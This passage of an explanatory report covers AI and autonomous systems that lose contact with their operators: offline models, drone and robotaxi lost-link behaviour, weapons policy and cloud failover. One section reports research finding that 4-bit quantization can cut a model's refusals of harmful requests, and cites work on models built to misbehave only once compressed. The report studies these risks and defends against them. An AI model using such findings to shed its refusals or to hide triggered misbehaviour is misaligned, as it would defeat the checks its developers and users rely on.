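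Every entry that a model wrote should carry the model's name and version. If a weaker offline model sorted patients for two days, the hospital will want to find those cases and check them again. The queue also needs encryption, since someone may capture the tablet before it reconnects.

### What an offline model loses besides accuracy

An offline model goes out of date. It has no information on which roads are blocked or which hospital is full unless someone enters it by hand, and it may present old information as current. Showing the date of the last update beside each answer is a simple precaution. While the device cannot receive updates, its security flaws stay open and the provider cannot correct or withdraw the model. Being offline removes many routes of attack, but an attacker can still use a nearby radio or an infected drive.

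Compression can also change which requests a model refuses. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and normally test this on the full model. The copy on a phone or laptop is usually a 4-bit version that nobody has tested the same way. Research in 2025 and 2026 found large effects in some compressed copies and none in others.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine versions, answer quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the original, while the share of harmful requests the model refused fell by 12 to 68 points. Someone who checked only answer quality would have approved all nine. Seven of them came from two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Versions with roughly 5, 6 or 8 bits per weight hardly changed. AI models did the grading, but a second one agreed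 with the first about every dangerous case.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found smaller effects, in both directions. Kaya tested three models of 3 to 4 billion weights, both by supplying the first few words of a compliant reply for the model to continue and by giving it *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around its refusals.

| Version | Test | Result | Source |
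|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 4 bits (GPTQ) | Harmful requests | Refusals down 68 points | Kadadekar |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits (GPTQ) | Harmful requests | Refusals down 12 points | Kadadekar |
| Six models, 5 to 8 bits | Harmful requests | Change of less than 3 points | Kadadekar |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 4 bits | Reply already begun | Harmful replies up from 18 to 24 percent | Kaya |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4 bits | Jailbreaks | Compliance down from 45 to 35 percent | Kaya |
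| Qwen3 4B, 4 bits | Both | No significant change | Kaya |
| All three models, 8 bits | Reply already begun | No significant change | Kaya |

Qwen2.5's compliance may have risen more than the table shows, because the AI judge missed many harmful replies that broke off early. Human labels put the increase at 19 points, though with a wide margin of error. Llama's 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so its fall in compliance is not clearly an improvement.

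Kaya then added random errors to the weights, of the same size as the rounding errors, and their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the real rounding errors reversed the change in behaviour, and doubling them made it larger. The change therefore comes from the particular pattern of rounding in each copy, and the number of bits does not predict it. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, did not change the behaviour of Qwen2.5 or Llama.

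Other work has also found mixed results. Kaya cites a 2025 audit by Kharinaev and colleagues of 66 compressed versions, in which no method was always the safest. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier research in which moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserved or even improved a model's trustworthiness. Compression also creates a risk of sabotage. Egashira and colleagues showed that someone can build a model that behaves well at full size but badly once a user compresses it, so testing the original would not reveal the problem.

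An operator with enough memory should therefore choose an 8-bit copy. Whichever copy they choose, they should give it and the original the same few hundred prompts while the link still works, and compare how often each refuses. Individual answers are a poor guide because Kaya's 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3 to 10 percent of prompts without changing the overall rate. The prompts should include legitimate questions that sound alarming, such as how much morphine would stop a patient's breathing, because a medic with no link has nobody else to ask if the model refuses.

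## Deciding what a machine may do when no one can reach it

A medic whose offline model refuses to answer can still treat the patient. When a driverless car or a drone can no longer exchange messages with its remote operator, a state engineers call *lost link*, there may be nobody nearby to take over, and the machine may be moving. Designers therefore have to choose beforehand what it will do.

### When to treat a link as lost

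The control station usually sends a short signal every second or so, and the machine restarts a timer each time one arrives. If the timer reaches a set limit, the machine treats the link as lost. A short limit makes a car react every time it enters a tunnel, but a longer limit lets it travel further unsupervised, about 140 metres in ten seconds at 50 km/h.

A link can also fail in only one direction. A jammer close to a drone blocks the operator's commands, but the operator's receiver may be many kilometres from the jammer and still pick up the drone's video. The operator then sees video from a drone that does not respond. The machine should therefore count the link as working only while it receives replies to its own messages, because a reply shows that both directions work.

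### Stop, hold, return, finish or decide

Most designs use some of the five actions below, often one after another.

| Action | Safe when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The machine is on the ground and out of the way | A car halts in a junction and blocks an ambulance |
| Hold position in the air or at sea | The break is likely to be short and energy is plentiful | A drone hovers over a crowd until its battery runs out |
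| Return to base | The way back is clear and the machine can check its own position | False satellite signals lead it somewhere else |
| Finish the approved task | A person approved it recently and little can have changed | People have since gathered where a drone is due to land |
| Go on deciding alone | Waiting is more dangerous than a likely mistake | The machine meets something its designers never tested |

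A ground robot uses almost no energy holding its position, but an aircraft has to save enough to get home. Suppose a quadcopter with a 40-minute battery loses its link 15 minutes out. It needs another 15 minutes to fly back and should keep 5 in reserve, so it can hover for 40 − 15 − 15 − 5 = 5 minutes. That is long enough to wait out a brief loss of signal, but a jammer may stay on for hours.

Returning home is a common default for drones that lose contact, but it fails if the drone has the wrong position. If spoofed signals shift its computed position 2 km east of its true one, the drone lands 2 km west of home while its readings show that it has arrived. In June 2012, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin tested a similar attack on a small helicopter drone hovering at White Sands, New Mexico. Their false signals made the drone's computed height rise, so it dropped to compensate,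 and a safety pilot had to take over to prevent a crash.

A drone that loses its link may also fail to turn back. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link, and a software fault kept it from returning. It flew into restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control.

A machine that has to return under jamming needs a way to find its position besides satellite navigation. It can add up its own measured movements, which works only for a short time because errors accumulate, or compare camera images with stored maps. If the result differs from the satellite position by more than the usual error, the machine should stop using the satellite signal.

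Finishing an approved task is safest soon after the approval. Someone who approves a delivery to a courtyard can see on camera that the courtyard is empty. It is probably still empty ten seconds later, but after an hour people may have entered, and the approval gives very little assurance that the delivery is still safe.

A driverless ship that loses its satellite link in a busy strait has to keep avoiding other ships without waiting for a person to decide. Designers can test that narrow task thousands of times in simulation. Choosing a new destination or a new target is a much broader task, and a broken link is a poor reason to let a machine make a choice its owners wouldn't otherwise trust it to make.

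### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, according to the local news site Hoodline (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. A city official said the cars had impeded emergency vehicles (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*). Waymo suspended the service and resumed it the next afternoon (Friedman, 2025, *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage*).

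Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car that is unsure can ask a remote employee for what the company calls a confirmation check. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but that the outage had caused "a concentrated spike" in requests. Staff could not answer them all promptly. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut knocked out mobile networks. It is unclear how much this contributed to the delays, but a car waiting for an answer stays stopped whether its request is in a queue or never arrived.

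To illustrate how such a queue can grow, suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 cars each reach a dark signal every four minutes of driving and ask for help at one in ten. They make 500 / 4 × 0.1 = 12.5 requests a minute. If staff can answer only 8 a minute, the queue grows until 180 cars are stuck and the 320 still moving make only 8 requests a minute. Each stuck car then waits about 180 / 8 = 22.5 minutes.

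The real delays may have been harder to clear. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society published a commentary noting that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

Waymo announced within days that it would update the software across its fleet, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). It planned to give the cars information about power outages, so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively, and to revise its emergency procedures. In the example above, halving the share of junctions at which cars ask for help would cut requests to about 6 a minute and eliminate the queue.

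Having the cars ask for human checks less often is a sensible fix if those checks rarely changed what the cars did. Waymo knows how its staff answered, so it should have the evidence to find out. Without that evidence, the company would be removing a safeguard at the junctions where traffic is most confused.

The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses Waymo to carry paying passengers, said after the outage that it was looking into the incident. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted regulators to require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be a much harder test, because it could damage roads and cut communications across the city.

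A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets emergency officials tell a robotaxi company to keep its cars out of an area, and gives the company two minutes to instruct its fleet. In an outage like San Francisco's, the instruction may not reach every car. Cars also need a rule they can follow on their own, such as pulling over clear of the junction after a minute without an answer.

### Why Ukrainian drones steer themselves at the end

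The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers using video from its onboard camera. The radio link tends to fail on the final approach, because hills and trees block the signal as the drone descends and jammers are often near the target. In open air, signal strength falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the jammer's signal at the drone is (10 / 0.5)² = 400 times as strong as the pilot's.

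Onboard guidance is meant to steer the drone through this last stretch without the pilot. In a typical system, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the video still works. Software on the drone then finds the same object in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes such software as an add-on that manufacturers can fit to different drones.

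A longer flight also needs navigation. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes drones that can find their position when jamming or spoofing makes satellite navigation useless. They compare roads, rivers and the shape of the land with satellite images stored before take-off.

In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot recalls a 20-kilometre strike on an apparent Russian tank and says it would have been impossible without help from AI. According to the war newsletter Trench Art, large-scale use of AI targeting began in 2025 on FPV drones and in 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

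How much the guidance improves accuracy is much less certain. The most relevant figures are below.

| Figure | Who reported it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Most FPV units hit 30–50% of targets; new pilots as few as 10% (2024) | The Christian Science Monitor, citing Reuters | One Ukrainian official |
| About 80% with AI | The same | The official's prediction |
| AI-guided drones three or four times as likely to hit (March 2025) | Breaking Defense (2025) | Comparison in a news article |
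| Most strikes by Hornet drones used AI guidance, with over 10,000 drones used in three months (September 2026) | Janes | One defence source; counts use, not hits |

The figures are not very consistent. If AI-guided drones hit 80 percent of the time and are three or four times as accurate as ordinary ones, ordinary drones hit only 20 to 27 percent of the time, which is below the official's estimate for most units. A unit that already hits half its targets could at best double its rate. Pilots may also save the more expensive AI drones for different targets, so a fair comparison would need similar targets, similar jamming and a count of every drone launched.

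The Hornet also shows how hard it is to tell from outside what a machine decides. Janes describes its system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cautions that the exact role of the AI is very difficult to establish. In a strike that used AI guidance, either a person or the software could have chosen the truck.

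### Keeping the pilot connected by fibre

A fibre-optic drone communicates with its pilot through a hair-thin glass fibre that it unwinds behind it, instead of by radio. The fibre carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone. Jamming does not affect it, so the pilot can see the target and break off the attack until the last moment.

The fibre adds weight and limits range. Fibre and spool together weigh about 0.12 kg per kilometre, so a drone that can lift 3 kg has 1.8 kg left for its warhead with a 10 km spool, and only 0.6 kg with a 20 km one. Matching the Hornet's range of over 200 km would take at least 24 kg of fibre and spool, far too much for a small aircraft. Fibre can also snag or snap, and the drone cannot turn as freely.

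A Ukrainian pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving targets badly, and that he expected fibre-optic drones to become more common. The software has probably improved since. Fibre doesn't help the crews of long-range drones, but for short flights where civilians may be near the target, it still seems the better choice because it lets a person stop the attack.

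### The American rule on lost communications

The US military's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines them as weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected. A drone that follows a tank its pilot marked is therefore semi-autonomous, even if it flies the last kilometre on its own.

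The Department of Defense's original *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required that, if communications degraded or failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), dropped that sentence, although the rule is often assumed to be unchanged.

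| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded or lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not engage new targets on their own | No specific rule, but listed as a cause of failure, with jamming and spoofing |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| A weapon cannot keep within its limits | End the attack or seek operator input | The same |
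| Semi-autonomous weapons exempt from senior review | Those that obey the lost-link rule | Those with no autonomous mode |

Both the 2012 and 2023 texts allow a drone that starts choosing its own targets when someone jams it, provided senior officials approve. Because such a drone has an autonomous mode, the 2023 text normally requires approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The 2012 text also required designers of ordinary semi-autonomous weapons to rule out this behaviour. The 2023 text dropped that requirement and exempts such weapons from senior approval based on how the military *intends* them to function.

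In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, welcomes several of the additions and reads the new limits as barring weapons unbounded in time and geography. A weapon that cannot keep within these limits must end the attack or request operator input, so if jamming has cut the link, it must end the attack. The rule does not apply while the weapon stays inside its approved time and area, even if nobody can reach it.

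The directive also does not require a person to approve each strike. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) calls this supposed requirement a myth. Senior officials can waive the special review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration.

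On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, so anyone applying the 2023 text should check whether a new version has replaced it. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026) describes a letter in which a senator asked how the update would protect against the risks of autonomous weapons and AI-generated target recommendations.

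Congress may also change the rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes provisions that would write some of the directive's testing requirements into law and make the Pentagon report incidents. A statute would be harder for the department to drop than the 2012 sentence was.

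### Military necessity and human judgement

The case for autonomy under jamming starts with the enemy's ability to choose when to jam. If a drone is useless without contact with its pilot, a cheap transmitter can defeat an expensive attack, and crews have to launch more drones from closer range. A drone that loses contact halfway through a dive may also hit something nobody chose as a target. An army that bans onboard guidance would give up an advantage its opponent might keep.

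Most of this argument supports letting a drone steer itself through jamming to a tank that a person has already marked, which is narrower than letting it choose its own targets. Supporters of wider autonomy would reply that some targets appear only after the link is lost, especially far behind the front. That is true, but mistakes are also hardest to notice in those conditions.

Opponents argue that jamming removes human judgement where errors are most likely. Smoke, decoys and fleeing people make recognition harder, and an enemy can arrange the scene to deceive the software. Thousands of drones running the same program may repeat the same mistake, with no operator able to see the pattern and stop them.

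The composition of traffic matters as much as the quality of the software. Suppose a program flags 95 percent of military vehicles correctly and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilian ones. The chance that a flagged vehicle is military is

P = 0.95 × m / (0.95 × m + 0.05 × (1 − m))

where m is the share of military vehicles on the road. If m is 80 percent, as it might be on a supply road that soldiers have watched for days, P is about 99 percent. If m is 5 percent, as on an ordinary road, P is only 50 percent, and every second vehicle the drone attacks is civilian. The same software could pass a test on the first road and be plainly unacceptable on the second.

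Defenders of autonomy fairly point out that people also make mistakes, particularly with broken-up video and a few seconds to decide, and that a commander can use judgement earlier by choosing the road, the hours and the type of target. In the example, the choice of road makes the software tolerable, but only while the traffic stays as the commander expected, so the permission should expire soon after it is given. For attacks on people, who can surrender or turn out to be civilians, choosing the area in advance is a weak substitute for having someone watch.

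International rules will take longer. On 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This gives them a mandate to work on a text but does not commit them to making it binding. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on firmer rules. The talks are held under a weapons convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

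### The link as a safeguard

A communications link can let an attacker into a system, but it also lets the people responsible for the system control it. When a model runs on its provider's servers, the provider can monitor requests, correct faults and withdraw the model from a customer who misuses it. The provider can do none of this on a disconnected device, and may not know that the software is running.

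This became a practical question in the Pentagon's dispute with AI companies in early 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the best current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The report adds that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any such model in a fully autonomous weapon.

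OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a "cloud-only deployment" for the Pentagon. OpenAI does not put its models on edge devices, where it thinks they could be used in autonomous lethal weapons. It also runs and updates its own classifiers, programs that check how people use the model, to verify that the department keeps to the agreed limits.

The condition is a technical barrier for the drones described above, because a model in a distant data centre cannot steer a jammed drone through its last 500 metres. But the model can still analyse images and suggest targets before take-off, and someone can load the result onto a drone that runs other software. The condition restricts where the model runs, so only the contract and the classifiers limit what people do with its answers.

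The contract permits "all lawful purposes", and SQ Magazine reports that it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. That clause may exclude little, because Directive 3000.09 does not generally require a person to approve each strike. The department also writes the policy, so it could narrow the clause further by changing its own rules. An unsigned commentary on longform.social says that the government had not published the full contract and that the terms for audits and enforcement were unclear.

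Military users object to cloud-only access because the supplier could switch it off during a war. They can use open-weight models or build their own instead, and then none of the provider's safeguards apply. Cloud-only access is therefore a good way for a company to control its own model, but it will not keep autonomous systems off the battlefield.

A device that has to work offline can keep part of the safeguard through a permission that expires. Its owner signs a digital certificate allowing certain functions until a set time, and the device needs contact to renew it. The owner can refuse to renew it if the device is stolen or develops a serious fault. But an attacker can disable those functions by jamming the device until the certificate runs out. The expiry should therefore apply only to functions that could cause serious harm without supervision. A medic's tablet, for example, should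 keep showing drug doses.

### An authority table for a delivery van

An *authority table* lists what a machine may do at each stage of a lost link. The example below covers a driverless electric van that takes medicines from a warehouse to clinics in one city. The van can cross junctions by itself when the traffic lights are out, and its operator has assigned it a parking place on each part of its route. The times are planning values for an ordinary day.

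| Time since last confirmed contact | The van may | The van may not | Permission expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | Drive normally | Exceed its usual limits | At 10 seconds |
| 10 seconds to 2 minutes | Continue its approved route at up to 30 km/h | Choose a new route or enter a tunnel | At 2 minutes |
| 2 to 15 minutes | Finish the current delivery if it can arrive in time; otherwise go to its parking place | Start another delivery | At 15 minutes |
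| 15 to 30 minutes | Drive to its parking place | Deliver anything | At 30 minutes |
| 30 minutes to 24 hours | Stay parked, keep the medicines cold and open for staff with a local code | Drive, even if the road looks clear | At 24 hours |
| Over 24 hours | Keep its lights, locks and cooling on while the battery lasts | Drive until someone has inspected it on site | When the inspector signs it off |

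If the van cannot reach its parking place within 30 minutes, it pulls over at the nearest safe kerb, away from junctions and ambulance entrances. No time limit applies to braking, avoiding people or moving aside for a fire engine, or to the van's duty to stop early if the battery runs low or its position becomes uncertain.

The times depend on how quickly the approved plan goes out of date. Suppose changes that matter to the route, such as a closed road, occur at random λ times an hour. The chance of at least one within t hours is

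P = 1 − e^(−λt)

On a day with one change every four hours, λ is 0.25 per hour, and the chance of at least one change is 6 percent after 15 minutes and 12 percent after 30. During an attack there might be two changes an hour, which raises these figures to 39 and 63 percent. The operator should then send the van a stricter table while the link still works, perhaps one that requires parking after five minutes. The van can also switch to that table by itself if it passes several dark traffic lights in a row.

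The timer needs protection, because an attacker who can reset it can keep the van driving. The van should measure elapsed time with its own internal clock, because an attacker can spoof satellite time. To confirm contact, the van sends a new random number and accepts only a reply that contains that number and the operator's digital signature, so a recording of an old reply won't work.

A table that works for one van can fail for a fleet. If a blackout cuts off 40 vans and they all head for the same car park, they will block the street outside it, as the robotaxis blocked one another. Each van therefore needs its own reserved space and enough battery to reach it from anywhere on its route.

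Someone with a jammer can still stop deliveries within half an hour. For urgent medicines such as insulin, the vans need a steering wheel and a physical key, and the clinics need the phone number of a driver who can reach the parking place on foot.

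## Switching between modes and testing the switch

A van that follows stricter rules after losing contact needs a rule for when to return to the normal ones. An office that switches from a cloud model to a local one needs a similar rule, as does a data centre running on generators. Even if each mode works well by itself, the system can fail while switching between them.

### When to switch

Chan and colleagues list three signs of a failing link: sudden changes in delay, in packet loss (the share of messages that never arrive) and in throughput. For power, the useful readings are the battery's charge and the voltage and frequency of the supply. Single readings jump around, so software usually works with a running average, such as

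new average = 0.8 × old average + 0.2 × latest reading

Suppose replies normally take 50 milliseconds and the system switches modes when the average exceeds 200. One reply of 500 milliseconds raises the average only to 140, but a second raises it to 212 and triggers the switch.

If the system switched back as soon as the average fell below 200, a link hovering around that figure would make it keep switching back and forth, which engineers call *flapping*. The usual remedy is to set a stricter threshold for returning than for leaving, and to require the readings to stay good for a set time before the system returns. The values below are illustrative, for an ambulance control room that transcribes calls with a cloud model and has a smaller model on site.

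| Reading | Weaker mode | Switch to it when | Return when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Local model | Average over 200 milliseconds | Under 100 milliseconds for 10 minutes |
| Packet loss | Local model | Over 5% for 10 seconds | Under 1% for 10 minutes |
| Test recording with a known transcript | Local model | Two wrong or missing answers in a row | 20 right answers in a row |
| Grid voltage | Battery or generator | Three dips in a minute | Steady for 30 minutes |
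| Battery charge | Urgent calls only | Below 40% | Above 60% and rising |

The test recording is included because a service can respond promptly and still be broken. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes such a failure during a long cloud outage in October of that year. Amazon's support site moved to another region as planned, but customers could not open support cases for almost three hours. The site was built to bypass its account-data system if that system failed to respond. Instead, the system sent invalid responses, which led the site to block legitimate customers.

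Flapping made the same outage worse. Automatic health checks alternately passed and failed healthy machines, which overloaded the checking system and delayed its checks. The delays then triggered automatic failover, which took working capacity out of service. Engineers turned automatic failover off for four and a half hours. AWS has since promised to limit how much capacity one load balancer (a system that spreads requests over many machines) can remove this way. Any automatic switch should probably have a similar limit and an off switch that staff can reach.

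The longer a switch takes, the longer a system should wait before switching back. A small image model that is already in memory can take over in a fraction of a second, but a chatbot may need half a minute to load its weights and process the conversation again.

Armies list their fallbacks in order in a *PACE plan*, which stands for primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. Chan and colleagues give the example of a platoon leader who has to report the platoon's position every minute. If the radio fails, the leader can try another one or report to someone with a better link to the commander. If the platoon has to stay silent, software can estimate its position from the last report and its likely movements. An estimated position can look exactly like a reported one on a map, so the commander has to know which it is.

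### Telling people which mode they are in

Killcommons takes the opposite approach with the offline computer for medics. The clinician's workflow stays the same with or without a link, and the interface hides the state of the network. Keeping the same layout is sensible, since nobody should have to learn a second one while treating casualties. Hiding the mode is riskier, because if the local model reads scans less accurately than the cloud one, clinicians need to know when they are using it so they can check its readings more carefully.

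One line at the top of the screen is enough: "Local model since 14:05. Hospital list last updated 13:50." A single sound can mark the change, but an alarm that repeats throughout the outage is worse than none because people learn to ignore it. Staff also need to be told when the system returns to normal, or they will keep checking every transcript by hand. The label that records which model wrote an entry should also include the mode, so that other software can read it.

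### A roadside unit with two models

*Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* (Bychkov, 2026) describes a roadside computer that runs AI for passing vehicles. While its link is up, the computer uses a full model in the cloud with an accuracy of 0.96. When the link fails, it switches to a quantised local model with an accuracy of about 0.87, which still meets the application's requirement of at least 0.85. The example is a theoretical calculation, with no simulation or hardware test.

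If the link is up 80 percent of the time, the hybrid's average accuracy is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.87 ≈ 0.94. The last two columns of the table give Bychkov's stability score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Design | Time without answers | Requests answered correctly | Score, link loss only | Score, link loss and poor images or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud only | 20% | 77% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Local only | None | 87% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
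| Hybrid | None, apart from the switches | 94% | 0.945 | 0.945 |

The weaker model alone would serve drivers better than the stronger cloud model alone. The cloud model alone would do better only if the link were up more than 91 percent of the time (0.87 / 0.96).

Bychkov judges each function of a system separately. A function has *strong* stability if no disturbance on a stated list ever pushes its quality below the minimum. It has *weak* stability if its quality may fall below the minimum but always recovers within a finite time. The hybrid has only weak stability, because its accuracy is below 0.85 for about 50 milliseconds at each switch. The score adds up the functions:

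Ψ = Σ w × R × T_max / (T_max + T_rec)

Here w is the function's importance, and R is the share of the expected disturbance that it can withstand. T_rec is the average time it takes to recover, and T_max is the longest acceptable time. Accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and has to recover within half a second. The speed of the local model (0.3) and reports to the operator (0.1) are unaffected by a lost link, so the hybrid scores

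0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) + 0.1 = 0.945

This is generous because the 50 milliseconds start only when the unit detects the loss. If detection takes three missed signals a second apart, recovery takes 3.05 seconds and the score drops to 0.48, barely better than the cloud-only design. Setting a deadline for each request works much better. The unit can wait 60 milliseconds for the cloud, then run the local model, which takes 20 milliseconds, and still meet the application's 100-millisecond limit.

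The local model's margin is very thin. It is 0.02 above the minimum, compared with 0.11 for the cloud model, and a dirty camera or a gradual change in traffic could use that up. Just confirming the margin takes a lot of data. If a test finds an accuracy of 0.87, it needs about

1.645² × 0.87 × 0.13 / 0.02² = 765

labelled cases to show with 95 percent confidence that the true figure is above 0.85. Night and heavy rain each need their own test of that size.

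The last column of the table shows how much the score depends on the list of disturbances. When the list includes sensor noise and outdated training data, the local-only design falls to 0.40 because it cannot recover without retraining. The hybrid stays at 0.945 on the assumption, which Bychkov calls illustrative, that the cloud model can compensate. The cloud model cannot compensate if the link is lost during fog, and an attacker with a jammer can wait for fog before cutting the link.

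### When an attacker chooses the mode

Jamming the roadside unit raises its error rate from 4 to 13 percent. The attacker may also know the local model well, since anyone can download an open-weight model or steal a roadside unit, and then prepare images that fool the model.

Forced downgrades are a known problem in network security. In 2014, Google researchers described POODLE, an attack that disrupted a browser's secure connections until the browser fell back to an encryption standard from 1996, which the attacker could partly break. Browser makers eventually removed the old standard, but a system that needs its weaker mode during real outages can't do the same.

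An attacker can exploit the waiting time that prevents flapping. In the control room described above, the link has to stay good for ten minutes before the system returns to the cloud. Five seconds of jamming every nine minutes would keep it in the weaker mode all day, with the transmitter on less than 1 percent of the time. If the design lengthens the wait after every failed return, the attacker can jam even less often. Setting a deadline for each request largely avoids the problem, because only the requests sent during those five seconds get the weaker answer. Where that isn't practical, the system should try a different link after a few failed returns and let an operator override the wait.

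#### Commands, permissions and faked recoveries

A command to change mode should carry a digital signature, a serial number and an expiry time, so that nobody can forge it or replay an old one. However, a system must also be able to enter its weaker mode when communications fail, without proof of who caused the outage, so an attacker with a jammer can always trigger the switch. An event that anyone could cause should therefore only remove permissions, as in the delivery van's authority table. For example, a roadside unit in local mode might still warn drivers to slow down but no longer signal that a junction is clear.

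An attacker can do more harm by faking a recovery than by causing an outage. A false base station could make a medic's tablet detect a restored link. The tablet might then send its stored patient records to the attacker, or switch from a working local model to a service that never responds. As with the van's timer, the tablet can check the service's identity by sending a fresh random number and verifying the signed reply. This doesn't show that the service is working properly, so the tablet should also send test questions, then a few real requests, before it moves everything back.

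A system can appear to have recovered when it has not, even without an attacker. On 24 April 2026, a control service in one of Microsoft's cloud regions failed, and engineers began to restore its previous version. *Azure status history* (Microsoft Azure, 2026) records that in one zone the service was more than 99 percent available again by 15:03. The trouble returned at 21:02 because the older version had not reached every group of machines. Waiting ten minutes, or even five hours, would not have revealed this, so someone had to check that the repair was complete.

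Unusually frequent switching is worth an alarm. If a unit normally switches twice a day at random times, eight or more switches in a day should happen by chance about once in two and a half years. But across 1,000 units, the same threshold would produce about one false alarm a day, so a fleet's operator should look for neighbouring units that switch together. Counting switches also misses the jammer that transmits every nine minutes, because the control room switches once and stays in the weaker mode, so the alarm also has to count failed attempts to leave that mode and the hours spent in it.

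### Why recovery can take longer than the repair

The Amazon outage of October 2025 began when a software fault deleted the network address of DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services depend on. Engineers restored the address in just over two and a half hours, but it took almost twelve more hours to restore everything else.

| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The database's address disappears |
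| 2:25 a.m. | The address is back, and servers across the region try to re-register |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the overloaded registration system |
| 5:28 a.m. | All servers are registered, but a backlog of network settings has built up |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings reach new machines at normal speed |
| 11:23 a.m. | Engineers start to ease the limits on requests |
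| 1:50 p.m. | Customers can start new virtual machines normally |

The system had so many servers to re-register that attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue, so it was fully busy but made no progress. AWS admits that it had no established procedure for this, and it is building tests of the registration system's recovery.

Repeated requests often stall recovery. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally gets 700. If every request fails and the software sending it makes four attempts, the service receives 2,800 a second, so doubling its capacity to 2,000 would not be enough. Retries also multiply when programs call one another. Three layers that each make four attempts can turn one request into 4³ = 64.

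Something similar happened to Microsoft on 3 February 2026. Engineers had just fixed a storage fault, and all the work it had held up resumed at once, overloading the service that lets programs prove their identity. Retries then overloaded a second region too. According to Microsoft Azure, engineers added capacity twice without success. Nearly four hours after the overload began, they started removing all traffic so the machines could recover. Half an hour later, they began gradually letting requests back in. The backlog was clear by 06:05, about six hours after the overload began.

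AI services can fail again while recovering in the same way. On 29 May, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI models began to recover at 12:40 after a three-hour fault, then failed again two hours later. Microsoft traced the second failure to a trusted internal service that was sending a large number of retries without a sufficient limit. Engineers moved the internal service's requests to a separate cluster, and the model service recovered at 17:05.

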